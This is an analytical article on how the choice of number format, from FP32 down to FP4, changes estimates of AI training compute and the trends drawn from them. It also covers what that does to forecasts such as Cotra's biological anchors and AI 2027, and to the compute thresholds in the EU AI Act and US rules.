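Utilisation usually falls when developers move to a shorter format. In Nvidia's tests of Llama 3 8B, FP8 made training only 33% faster than BF16. Developers of the AI framework PyTorch got a similar result with DeepSeek-V3 on B200 chips. The 8-bit format MXFP8 has up to twice the peak speed of BF16, but it made training at most 41% faster, even with a faster library for communication between chips. If BF16 utilisation were 40%, a 41% speedup would mean that MXFP8 utilisation was 28%.

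These measurements also help settle how much money DeepSeek saved by using FP8. A participant in the online discussion *Simple reasons for DeepSeek V3 and R1 efficiencies* credited 8-bit training with a fourfold cut in cost. Another replied that FP8's theoretical speed is almost always only twice that of BF16. Speedups of 33% to 41% would cut the chip time by 25% to 29%. If V3 gained that much, the same run in BF16 would have reached roughly 25% of the BF16 peak, which is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model on chips with slow links.

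The same issue affects estimates of a run's cost. For models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI divides the number of operations by the H800's peak speed times a utilisation rate of 15% to 35%, then multiplies the hours by a rental price. It uses the BF16 peak unless the developer reports training in FP8. Switching to the FP8 peak with the same utilisation halves the estimated cost, which is about twice the saving that measured speedups support. A better rule would be to multiply the BF16 utilisation rate by about 0.7 for FP8, which turns a typical range of 30% to 50% into 20% to 35%.

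### When the paper doesn't state a precision

The chip-time method became popular through OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and Compute*. OpenAI counted operations where it could. For the remaining models, it multiplied GPU time by peak speed and an assumed utilisation, usually 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation "regardless of numerical precision", according to the original chart's caption, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces.

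OpenAI gave no rule for choosing a peak, and at the time it hardly needed one. The GPUs in its worked examples, from the GTX 580 to the Titan X, came out before Nvidia made chips with 16-bit arithmetic, so FP32 was the obvious choice. For AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom, two GTX 580s ran for five to six days:

2 × 1.58 trillion FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

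Counting operations gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI estimated compute for four other models using both methods, and the largest disagreement was about 40%. The methods agree well when the precision is known.

By the time Epoch AI wrote its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, researchers had V100s and A100s, and the choice of precision mattered. The guide recommends assuming FP32 when in doubt, particularly for work from before 2019, because most software used it by default. For large models from companies, it recommends assuming the fastest 16-bit format, since companies had engineers who could set it up and a strong reason to save money. Epoch AI also asked some PhD students, most of whom made no active effort to speed up their training.

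The guide is cautious about matrix units. They worked well only if a model met certain conditions, for example that the dimensions of its matrices were multiples of 8. It therefore suggests using the ordinary FP16 speed or lowering the utilisation rate. In its own example it chose the second option. OpenAI had trained the image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 V100-days without stating a precision, and Epoch AI assumed matrix FP16 at 30% utilisation:

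| Assumed speed on the V100 | Trillion FLOP/s | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, vector | 16 | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| FP16, vector | 31 | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| FP16, matrix (Epoch AI's choice) | 125 | 8.1 × 10²¹ |

This choice of precision is reasonable for a large OpenAI model from 2020, but it can change the compute estimate by a factor of eight. When Epoch AI compared both estimation methods on models with enough data, the estimates differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

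If the chip is unknown, the guide gives average speeds by year, based on the hardware in 35 publications. The FP16 averages are about 2 to 12 times the FP32 averages. For 2019 and 2020, the FP16 average is 420 trillion FLOP/s, which is above even a single A100's peak, so the data presumably include devices made up of several chips. This makes it easy to divide by the wrong number of devices, which would compound any error from assuming the wrong precision.

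Under the current rules for its database of AI models, in *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers counting operations because this avoids guesses about utilisation. It suggests FP32 as the typical format before 2019 and a utilisation of 30% to 50% for large runs. It also grades each estimate by its margin of error at 90% probability, which is a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI grades its estimate for the medical language model MedBERT as "likely". MedBERT's developers used one V100 for a week but didn't report the precision or whether they used the matrix units, which could change the estimate fourfold. On an H100, the gap between FP32 and BF16 is 15-fold, which would exceed the factor of 10 allowed for a "likely" estimate.

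For a study of the largest training runs, Epoch AI used a fixed order:

1. Use the format that the paper or code gives.
2. Otherwise, use the 16-bit matrix speed if the chip has one.
3. Otherwise, use the 16-bit vector speed if it is an advantage on that chip and the model came out after 22 June 2017.
4. Otherwise, use FP32.

The study never assumes TF32, because every chip in its data that supports TF32 is faster at 16 bits. Its fixed order of assumed formats reverses the guide's general default. For a 2018 model trained on V100s whose paper gives no format, the rule of thumb for models before 2019 suggests 16 trillion FLOP/s (FP32), while the fixed order gives 125 trillion (FP16). The higher figure is probably better for the study's purpose, since it covers only models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they came out. FP32 would be the safer guess for a university model of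 the same year.

### Comparing runs from different years

In that study of the largest runs, the trend also depends on the starting year. Among models published since 2018, the speed of the training chips in the format each run used grew 1.4-fold a year. Starting in 2017 raises the rate to 1.6-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to gains of about 31-fold and 110-fold. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, but in the specification sheets, Nvidia's FP16 speed also seems to grow much faster if the series starts just before matrix units arrived.

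Total training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year in the same study, mostly because developers used more chips for longer. Assuming the wrong precision can distort that rate while developers are adopting a new format. If developers switch from FP32 to 16-bit matrix units over five years, as in the survey, an analyst who estimates every run from chip time but keeps using the FP32 peak will increasingly underestimate compute. On the V100, the estimates would start out correct and end up at one-eighth of the true value. This error of three doublings in five years, or 0.6 a year, would make 4.2-fold annual growth look like 2.8-fold. The move to FP8 can cause a smaller error in the opposite direction. If the analyst doubles the peak and leaves utilisation unchanged, the estimates end up as much as twice too high, and 4.2-fold growth looks like 4.8-fold.

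Precision can't explain the best-known disagreement about how fast training compute has grown. OpenAI found that the compute used for leading results grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covered more than 120 models, compared with OpenAI's 15 or so, and found a doubling time of around six months. Even if a mistake about precision had made OpenAI's last estimate eight times too high, the corrected doubling time would be only about 4.1 months. The choice of models matters more, and utilisation may too. Epoch AI often assumed 10% utilisation in that study.

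A change of format also affects how analysts divide progress between more compute and better algorithms. They usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, so if they overestimate that growth, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa. Suppose a developer repeats a BF16 run in FP8, on the same chips for the same time, and processes 1.4 times as many tokens. For small models, the formula from Kim and colleagues implies that each FP8 operation contributes 97% as much to training as a BF16 operation. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 0.97 ≈ 1.36.

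| How the analyst estimates compute | Growth in compute | Change attributed to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | × 1.4 | × 0.97 |
| Chip time, FP8 peak, 40% utilisation for both runs | × 2.0 | × 0.68 |
| Chip time, BF16 peak, 40% utilisation for both runs | × 1.0 | × 1.36 |

The developer changed only the number format, but algorithms appear to get a third worse in one row and a third better in another. Counting operations is the most accurate method, although it treats an operation on fewer bits as equal to one on more bits, as Epoch AI's database does by design. Any loss in training quality from using fewer bits therefore looks like slightly worse algorithms. That loss could be much larger at 4 bits.

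Counting operations also misclassifies some algorithmic research as growth in compute. The scale factors and rounding methods that make FP4 training work are algorithmic advances, but their main effect is to let a chip do more operations per second.

Using the wrong precision distorts a trend most when an analyst estimates one run's compute from chip time and another's by counting operations. If the analyst correctly counts the operations in a 2016 FP32 run, but estimates a 2023 run on H100s by multiplying chip time by the FP32 peak and the BF16 utilisation, the 2023 estimate would be one-fifteenth of the true figure. The analyst would then credit nearly four doublings of hardware progress to better algorithms.

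## Forecasts and legal thresholds: which precision they assume

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much computing power developers will be able to afford, and the growth rate used to estimate this usually comes from hardware studies. The forecasts often don't specify a number format. Compounded over ten years, the published growth rates give results that differ by a factor of about four, but this shifts a forecast by only about a year as long as AI companies keep raising their spending quickly. Laws that regulate models by training compute don't specify a format either. The choice of format makes little difference to a model's total training compute, but it can halve or double the number of chips that a rule for data centres covers.

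### Biological anchors and the takeoff model

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as big an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra compared the compute needed to train such a model, estimated partly from the human brain, with the compute a developer could buy. The latter depends on hardware prices and spending, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

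Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. The inputs don't specify a number format, and the starting value fits more than one. At the assumed rate, a dollar would have bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. A V100 cost about $10,000 at the time, so it would have had to perform 10²¹ operations over its lifetime to match. That takes two years at full speed in FP32, or three months in matrix FP16. Both are possible, because a chip lasts for years but reaches only part of its peak speed. A report on the brain's computing power from Cotra's employer, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), puts the V100 at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is close to the chip's 16-bit matrix peak and about six times its FP32 speed.

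The level of FLOP per dollar matters in this forecast because Cotra compares it with a fixed requirement in FLOP. Switching from FP32 to matrix FP16 on a V100 raises FLOP per dollar eightfold, equal to three doublings, or seven and a half years of Cotra's price trend. In 2022 Cotra raised the starting value for 2025 by slightly more than eightfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra had spent most of the time on the compute requirement and relatively little on price-performance.

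Other forecasters faced the same ambiguity. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked for the lowest price of 1 GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The question, as quoted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, does not specify a precision. At Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000, an H100 supplied 1 GFLOPS for 42 cents in FP32 and for less than 3 cents in matrix FP16. The median answers of the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, implied that prices would halve every 4.1 years. Over ten years, computing performance per dollar would grow about fivefold at that rate and 16-fold at Cotra's. That is roughly a threefold difference, while the FP16 and FP32 price trends of Del Sozzo and colleagues differ by a factor of two over a decade.

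Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute". The explanation gives no bit width for training compute.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates "physical FLOP" from investment and price-performance and adjusts separately for algorithms, much as Cotra's model does. In both models, a new number format counts as hardware progress if the forecaster starts measuring FLOP per dollar in that format. If the forecaster keeps using 16-bit figures, the gain from a shorter format may not count at all. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relies mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that a 2019 image classifier needed 44 times fewer training operations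 than AlexNet to reach the same performance. That method wouldn't detect the gain from a shorter format, which makes each operation cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

The main problem with these forecasts was their estimate of algorithmic progress, not their choice of precision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and FLOP per dollar but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 14-fold and 59,000-fold, a larger difference than any choice of number format could cause.

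### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the computing power behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean states that FLOP means FP16 operations throughout, apart from a few figures marked as FP8.

Dean expected the speed of Nvidia's leading chip to rise from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the H100 to 6 × 10¹⁵ on Rubin, three years later. Larger dies account for a factor of 2.4, which leaves a 2.5-fold gain for the same area of silicon, or 1.35-fold a year. Dean notes that this matches Epoch AI's historical trend. Epoch AI first estimated that rate for FP32, but its current 16-bit series grows at almost the same rate, 36% a year, so the difference in format doesn't undermine the comparison. The difference in what is measured is more serious, because Epoch AI's trend is for whole chips, including any growth in die size, while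 Dean's 1.35-fold rate is for a fixed area of silicon. Per chip, Dean's numbers imply growth of 82% a year.

Dean measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents based on TPP, which count a GB300 as 3.8 H100s. The 8-bit unit that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses by default counts it as 2.5. Comparing Dean's forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 with 8-bit totals could therefore show a shortfall of up to a third from the difference in units alone. At Dean's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year, a one-third shortfall is equivalent to a delay of about six months.

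Dean estimates that the largest training run by early 2027 will use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁸ in FP8. The doubling assumes that FP8 training reaches the same share of its peak speed as FP16 training. With the 33% to 41% speedups that Nvidia and PyTorch's developers measured, the same chips would do only about 2.7 × 10²⁸ to 2.8 × 10²⁸ FP8 operations in the same time.

The number format has a larger effect on Dean's estimate of how many AI researchers could work at once. One calculation assumes a 10-trillion-parameter model on a thousand specialised chips, each with 17.8 trillion bytes of memory. In FP4, the weights take up 5 trillion bytes, and the remaining memory holds the working data for about 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in total. In FP8, the weights and working data would both take up twice the space, and by Dean's formula only 120,000 copies would fit, each running at the same speed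 as before. In FP16, the weights alone would need 20 trillion bytes, more than a chip can hold.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since built a model that predicts when AI could fully automate coding and then AI research. The group's descriptions of the December 2025 and mid-2026 versions don't specify a number format for training compute. In the 2026 update, the group called the idea that a single compute figure determines capability "increasingly fraught". It also switched the main display on its website from effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks.

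The model converts one into the other with

ECI = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(effective compute),

where *a* and *b* are constants chosen to match the current score of 161 and its current growth of 15 points a year. If an analyst doubled every compute figure, past and future, *a* would fall slightly and the forecast would stay the same. So a mistake about the level of compute cancels out here, unlike in Cotra's forecast.

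Changing format partway through the data introduces an error that doesn't cancel out. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and each tenfold increase is worth 15 points. If analysts switch from 16-bit to 8-bit peaks in the year they use for calibration, compute seems to grow 20-fold, and each tenfold increase seems to be worth only 11.5 points. The model would then predict a gain of 11.5 points for the next year instead of 15.

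| Forecast | Precision | How a new format would count |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Not named in the inputs | As hardware if the forecaster updates FLOP per dollar, otherwise not at all |
| Davidson | Not named in the AI Futures account | As hardware if training compute includes it, otherwise as software or not at all |
| Dean | FP16 for training, TPP for chip stocks, FP4 or FP8 for running models | As hardware in TPP and as more copies of a model, but not in FP16 totals |
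| AI Futures Project | Not named in either account | As hardware if training compute includes it, otherwise as software |

### Ten years of price-performance

Forecasters can use several published rates to project FLOP per dollar. The table shows how much FLOP per dollar would grow in ten years at each rate. It also shows how long total compute would take to grow a thousandfold if spending grew 2.4-fold a year, as Dean expects for the leading AI company, and if spending stayed constant.

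| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Gain in ten years | Years to 1,000 times the compute, spending up 2.4-fold a year | Years to 1,000 times the compute, constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Roughly the FP32 rate of Del Sozzo and colleagues | 14-fold | 6.1 | 26 |
| 32% | Cotra | 16-fold | 6.0 | 25 |
| 41% | FP16 rate of Del Sozzo and colleagues | 31-fold | 5.7 | 20 |
| 49% | Epoch AI's sales data, in TPP | 54-fold | 5.4 | 17 |

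After ten years, the lowest and highest hardware growth rates give results that differ by a factor of nearly four. But if spending grows at Dean's rate, total compute reaches a thousandfold increase only about eight months later under the lowest rate than under the highest. Spending accounts for roughly 70% to 77% of the growth in total compute, measured in doublings, so even a large change in the hardware rate has a modest effect.

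Recent spending has grown even faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Five more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $41 trillion a year, more than the entire US economy produces. Spending growth therefore has to slow greatly within a few years, and the choice of hardware trend will matter more when it does. With constant spending, the highest rate reaches a thousandfold increase nine years sooner than the lowest.

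Precision explains only part of this nine-year gap, because the 49% rate also reflects which chips people bought. The FP32 and FP16 rates of Del Sozzo and colleagues are a better guide to the effect of precision because they cover the same chips. At those two rates, the times needed for a thousandfold increase differ by about five months with growing spending and six years with constant spending.

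### Our World in Data's FP32 chart

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts price-performance in FP32. It uses FP32 to compare different hardware consistently, and notes that newer chips often support faster, less precise formats. The data come from Epoch AI's hardware dataset, with launch prices adjusted for inflation. The chart covers GPUs used for notable AI models or designed for machine learning, but leaves out Google's TPUs.

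Consistency is a good reason to use FP32 for a long historical chart. But the page also links improvement in this measure to the falling cost of training AI systems, and that link has weakened. A dollar spent on a GB300 buys less FP32 speed than one spent on an H100, but more of the 16-bit matrix speed that developers use. A reader who used the chart to judge training costs would conclude that Nvidia's newest chips had made training more expensive. The page also describes the speeds as AI benchmark results, which seems to be a mistake, because Epoch AI's figures are mostly peak speeds from specification sheets.

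### Training-compute thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (restated in the guidelines of the European Commission, 2025). The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", without specifying a precision. One FP4 multiplication therefore counts the same as one FP32 multiplication.

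The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model above it counts as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that compute here combines model size and the amount of training data. By the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, whatever number format it uses.

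Developers can't get a finished model below a threshold by quantising it (storing its numbers in a shorter format). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the compute count for the quantised version includes the compute that went into the original. The developer can still contest the presumption of systemic risk.

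American rules have used a higher threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a law on transparency and safety at the largest AI developers, took effect in 2026 with the same number and wording. The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025, also used 10²⁶ to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

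None of these definitions specifies a bit width. The American wording covers integer operations, but the EU definition, read literally, would exclude multiplications between 8-bit integers. This gap matters little in practice at the moment because developers train large models in floating-point formats.

Precision can still affect whether a model seems to pass a threshold if the developer or a regulator estimates compute from chip time. For DeepSeek-V3, combining the FP8 peak with a utilisation rate typical of BF16 doubles the estimate. For a run 1.6 times as large as V3's, this mistake would put the estimate just above the EU threshold when the correct count is about half the threshold. Regulators have a chance to catch such mistakes because providers must include their method of calculation when they notify the Commission, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and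 Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The compute of the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so a twofold overcount of compute makes a developer's largest model pass a threshold only about six months early. This shift is small compared with the uncertainty in forecasts of how many models a rule will cover. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

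### The threshold for computing clusters

Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report large computing clusters. It covered linked machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Here the missing bit width matters much more, because the same cluster has a different maximum speed in each format. Dividing 10²⁰ by each chip's dense peak speed gives the number of chips that would reach the threshold:

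| Format | Number of H100s | Number of GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, vector | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |
| 16-bit, matrix | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point, matrix | 51,000 | 20,000 |
| 4-bit floating-point, matrix | not supported | 6,700 |

Dean thought that OpenAI had a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in 2024. At 16 bits, it would reach 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 1% below the threshold. In FP8, it would reach nearly twice the threshold. The phrase "theoretical maximum" fits the 8-bit figure better, since the H100 can train models in FP8. It could even mean the sparse figure, which would again halve the number of chips needed to reach the threshold.

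The ambiguity would have grown with newer chips. Counting operations in the shortest format instead of 16 bits changes the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of two for the H100 and six for the GB300. In FP4, 6,700 GB300s would be enough, a far smaller cluster than those the order seems to have targeted. Developers have begun to train models in FP4, so a company couldn't easily argue that FP4 speed was irrelevant to training.

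### Should a threshold take precision into account?

*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that FLOP/s and memory bandwidth no longer mean the same thing on every chip, because chips differ in their number formats, memory and basic operations. Some chips even have a particular model's design built into the silicon. On this view, the usual measures can't compare such hardware fairly, and future improvements are less likely to follow past trends.

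The case for a simple count is that developers can calculate it and regulators can check it. The Commission describes training compute as "straightforward for providers to estimate", in a passage that PPC Land quotes. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission preferred one threshold to a list of tasks or capabilities. A threshold that depended on precision would require developers to record how many operations they did in each format, including the operations in an FP8 run that stay in BF16 or FP32.

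Multiplying each operation by its number of bits, as TPP does, would also make a legal compute count less accurate in most cases. An FP8 operation would count as half a 16-bit operation, but the formula of Kim and colleagues implies that it contributes 86% to 97% as much to training. A developer could therefore halve a model's official compute by switching from 16-bit to FP8, with almost no loss of quality. An unadjusted count overstates the FP8 run's effective compute by at most about 16%.

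At 4 bits, neither method is accurate. By the same formula, an NVFP4 operation is worth between 0.38 and 0.83 of a BF16 operation, depending on the size of the run. An unadjusted count would therefore overstate the training value of the compute by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6, and a count weighted by bits would understate it by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3. The unadjusted count is safer for regulators who worry more about missing a dangerous model than about including a harmless one.

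For clusters, the critics have a stronger case, and the problem is easier to fix. A rule could specify dense 16-bit speed, which is on the specification sheet of nearly every current AI chip. It could also use TPP, since weighting operations by bit length works better for a chip's peak speed than for training. A limit of 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits corresponds to a total TPP of 1.6 billion. That is about 101,000 H100s at either 16 or 8 bits, or 27,000 GB300s if the rule counts their faster FP4 operations.
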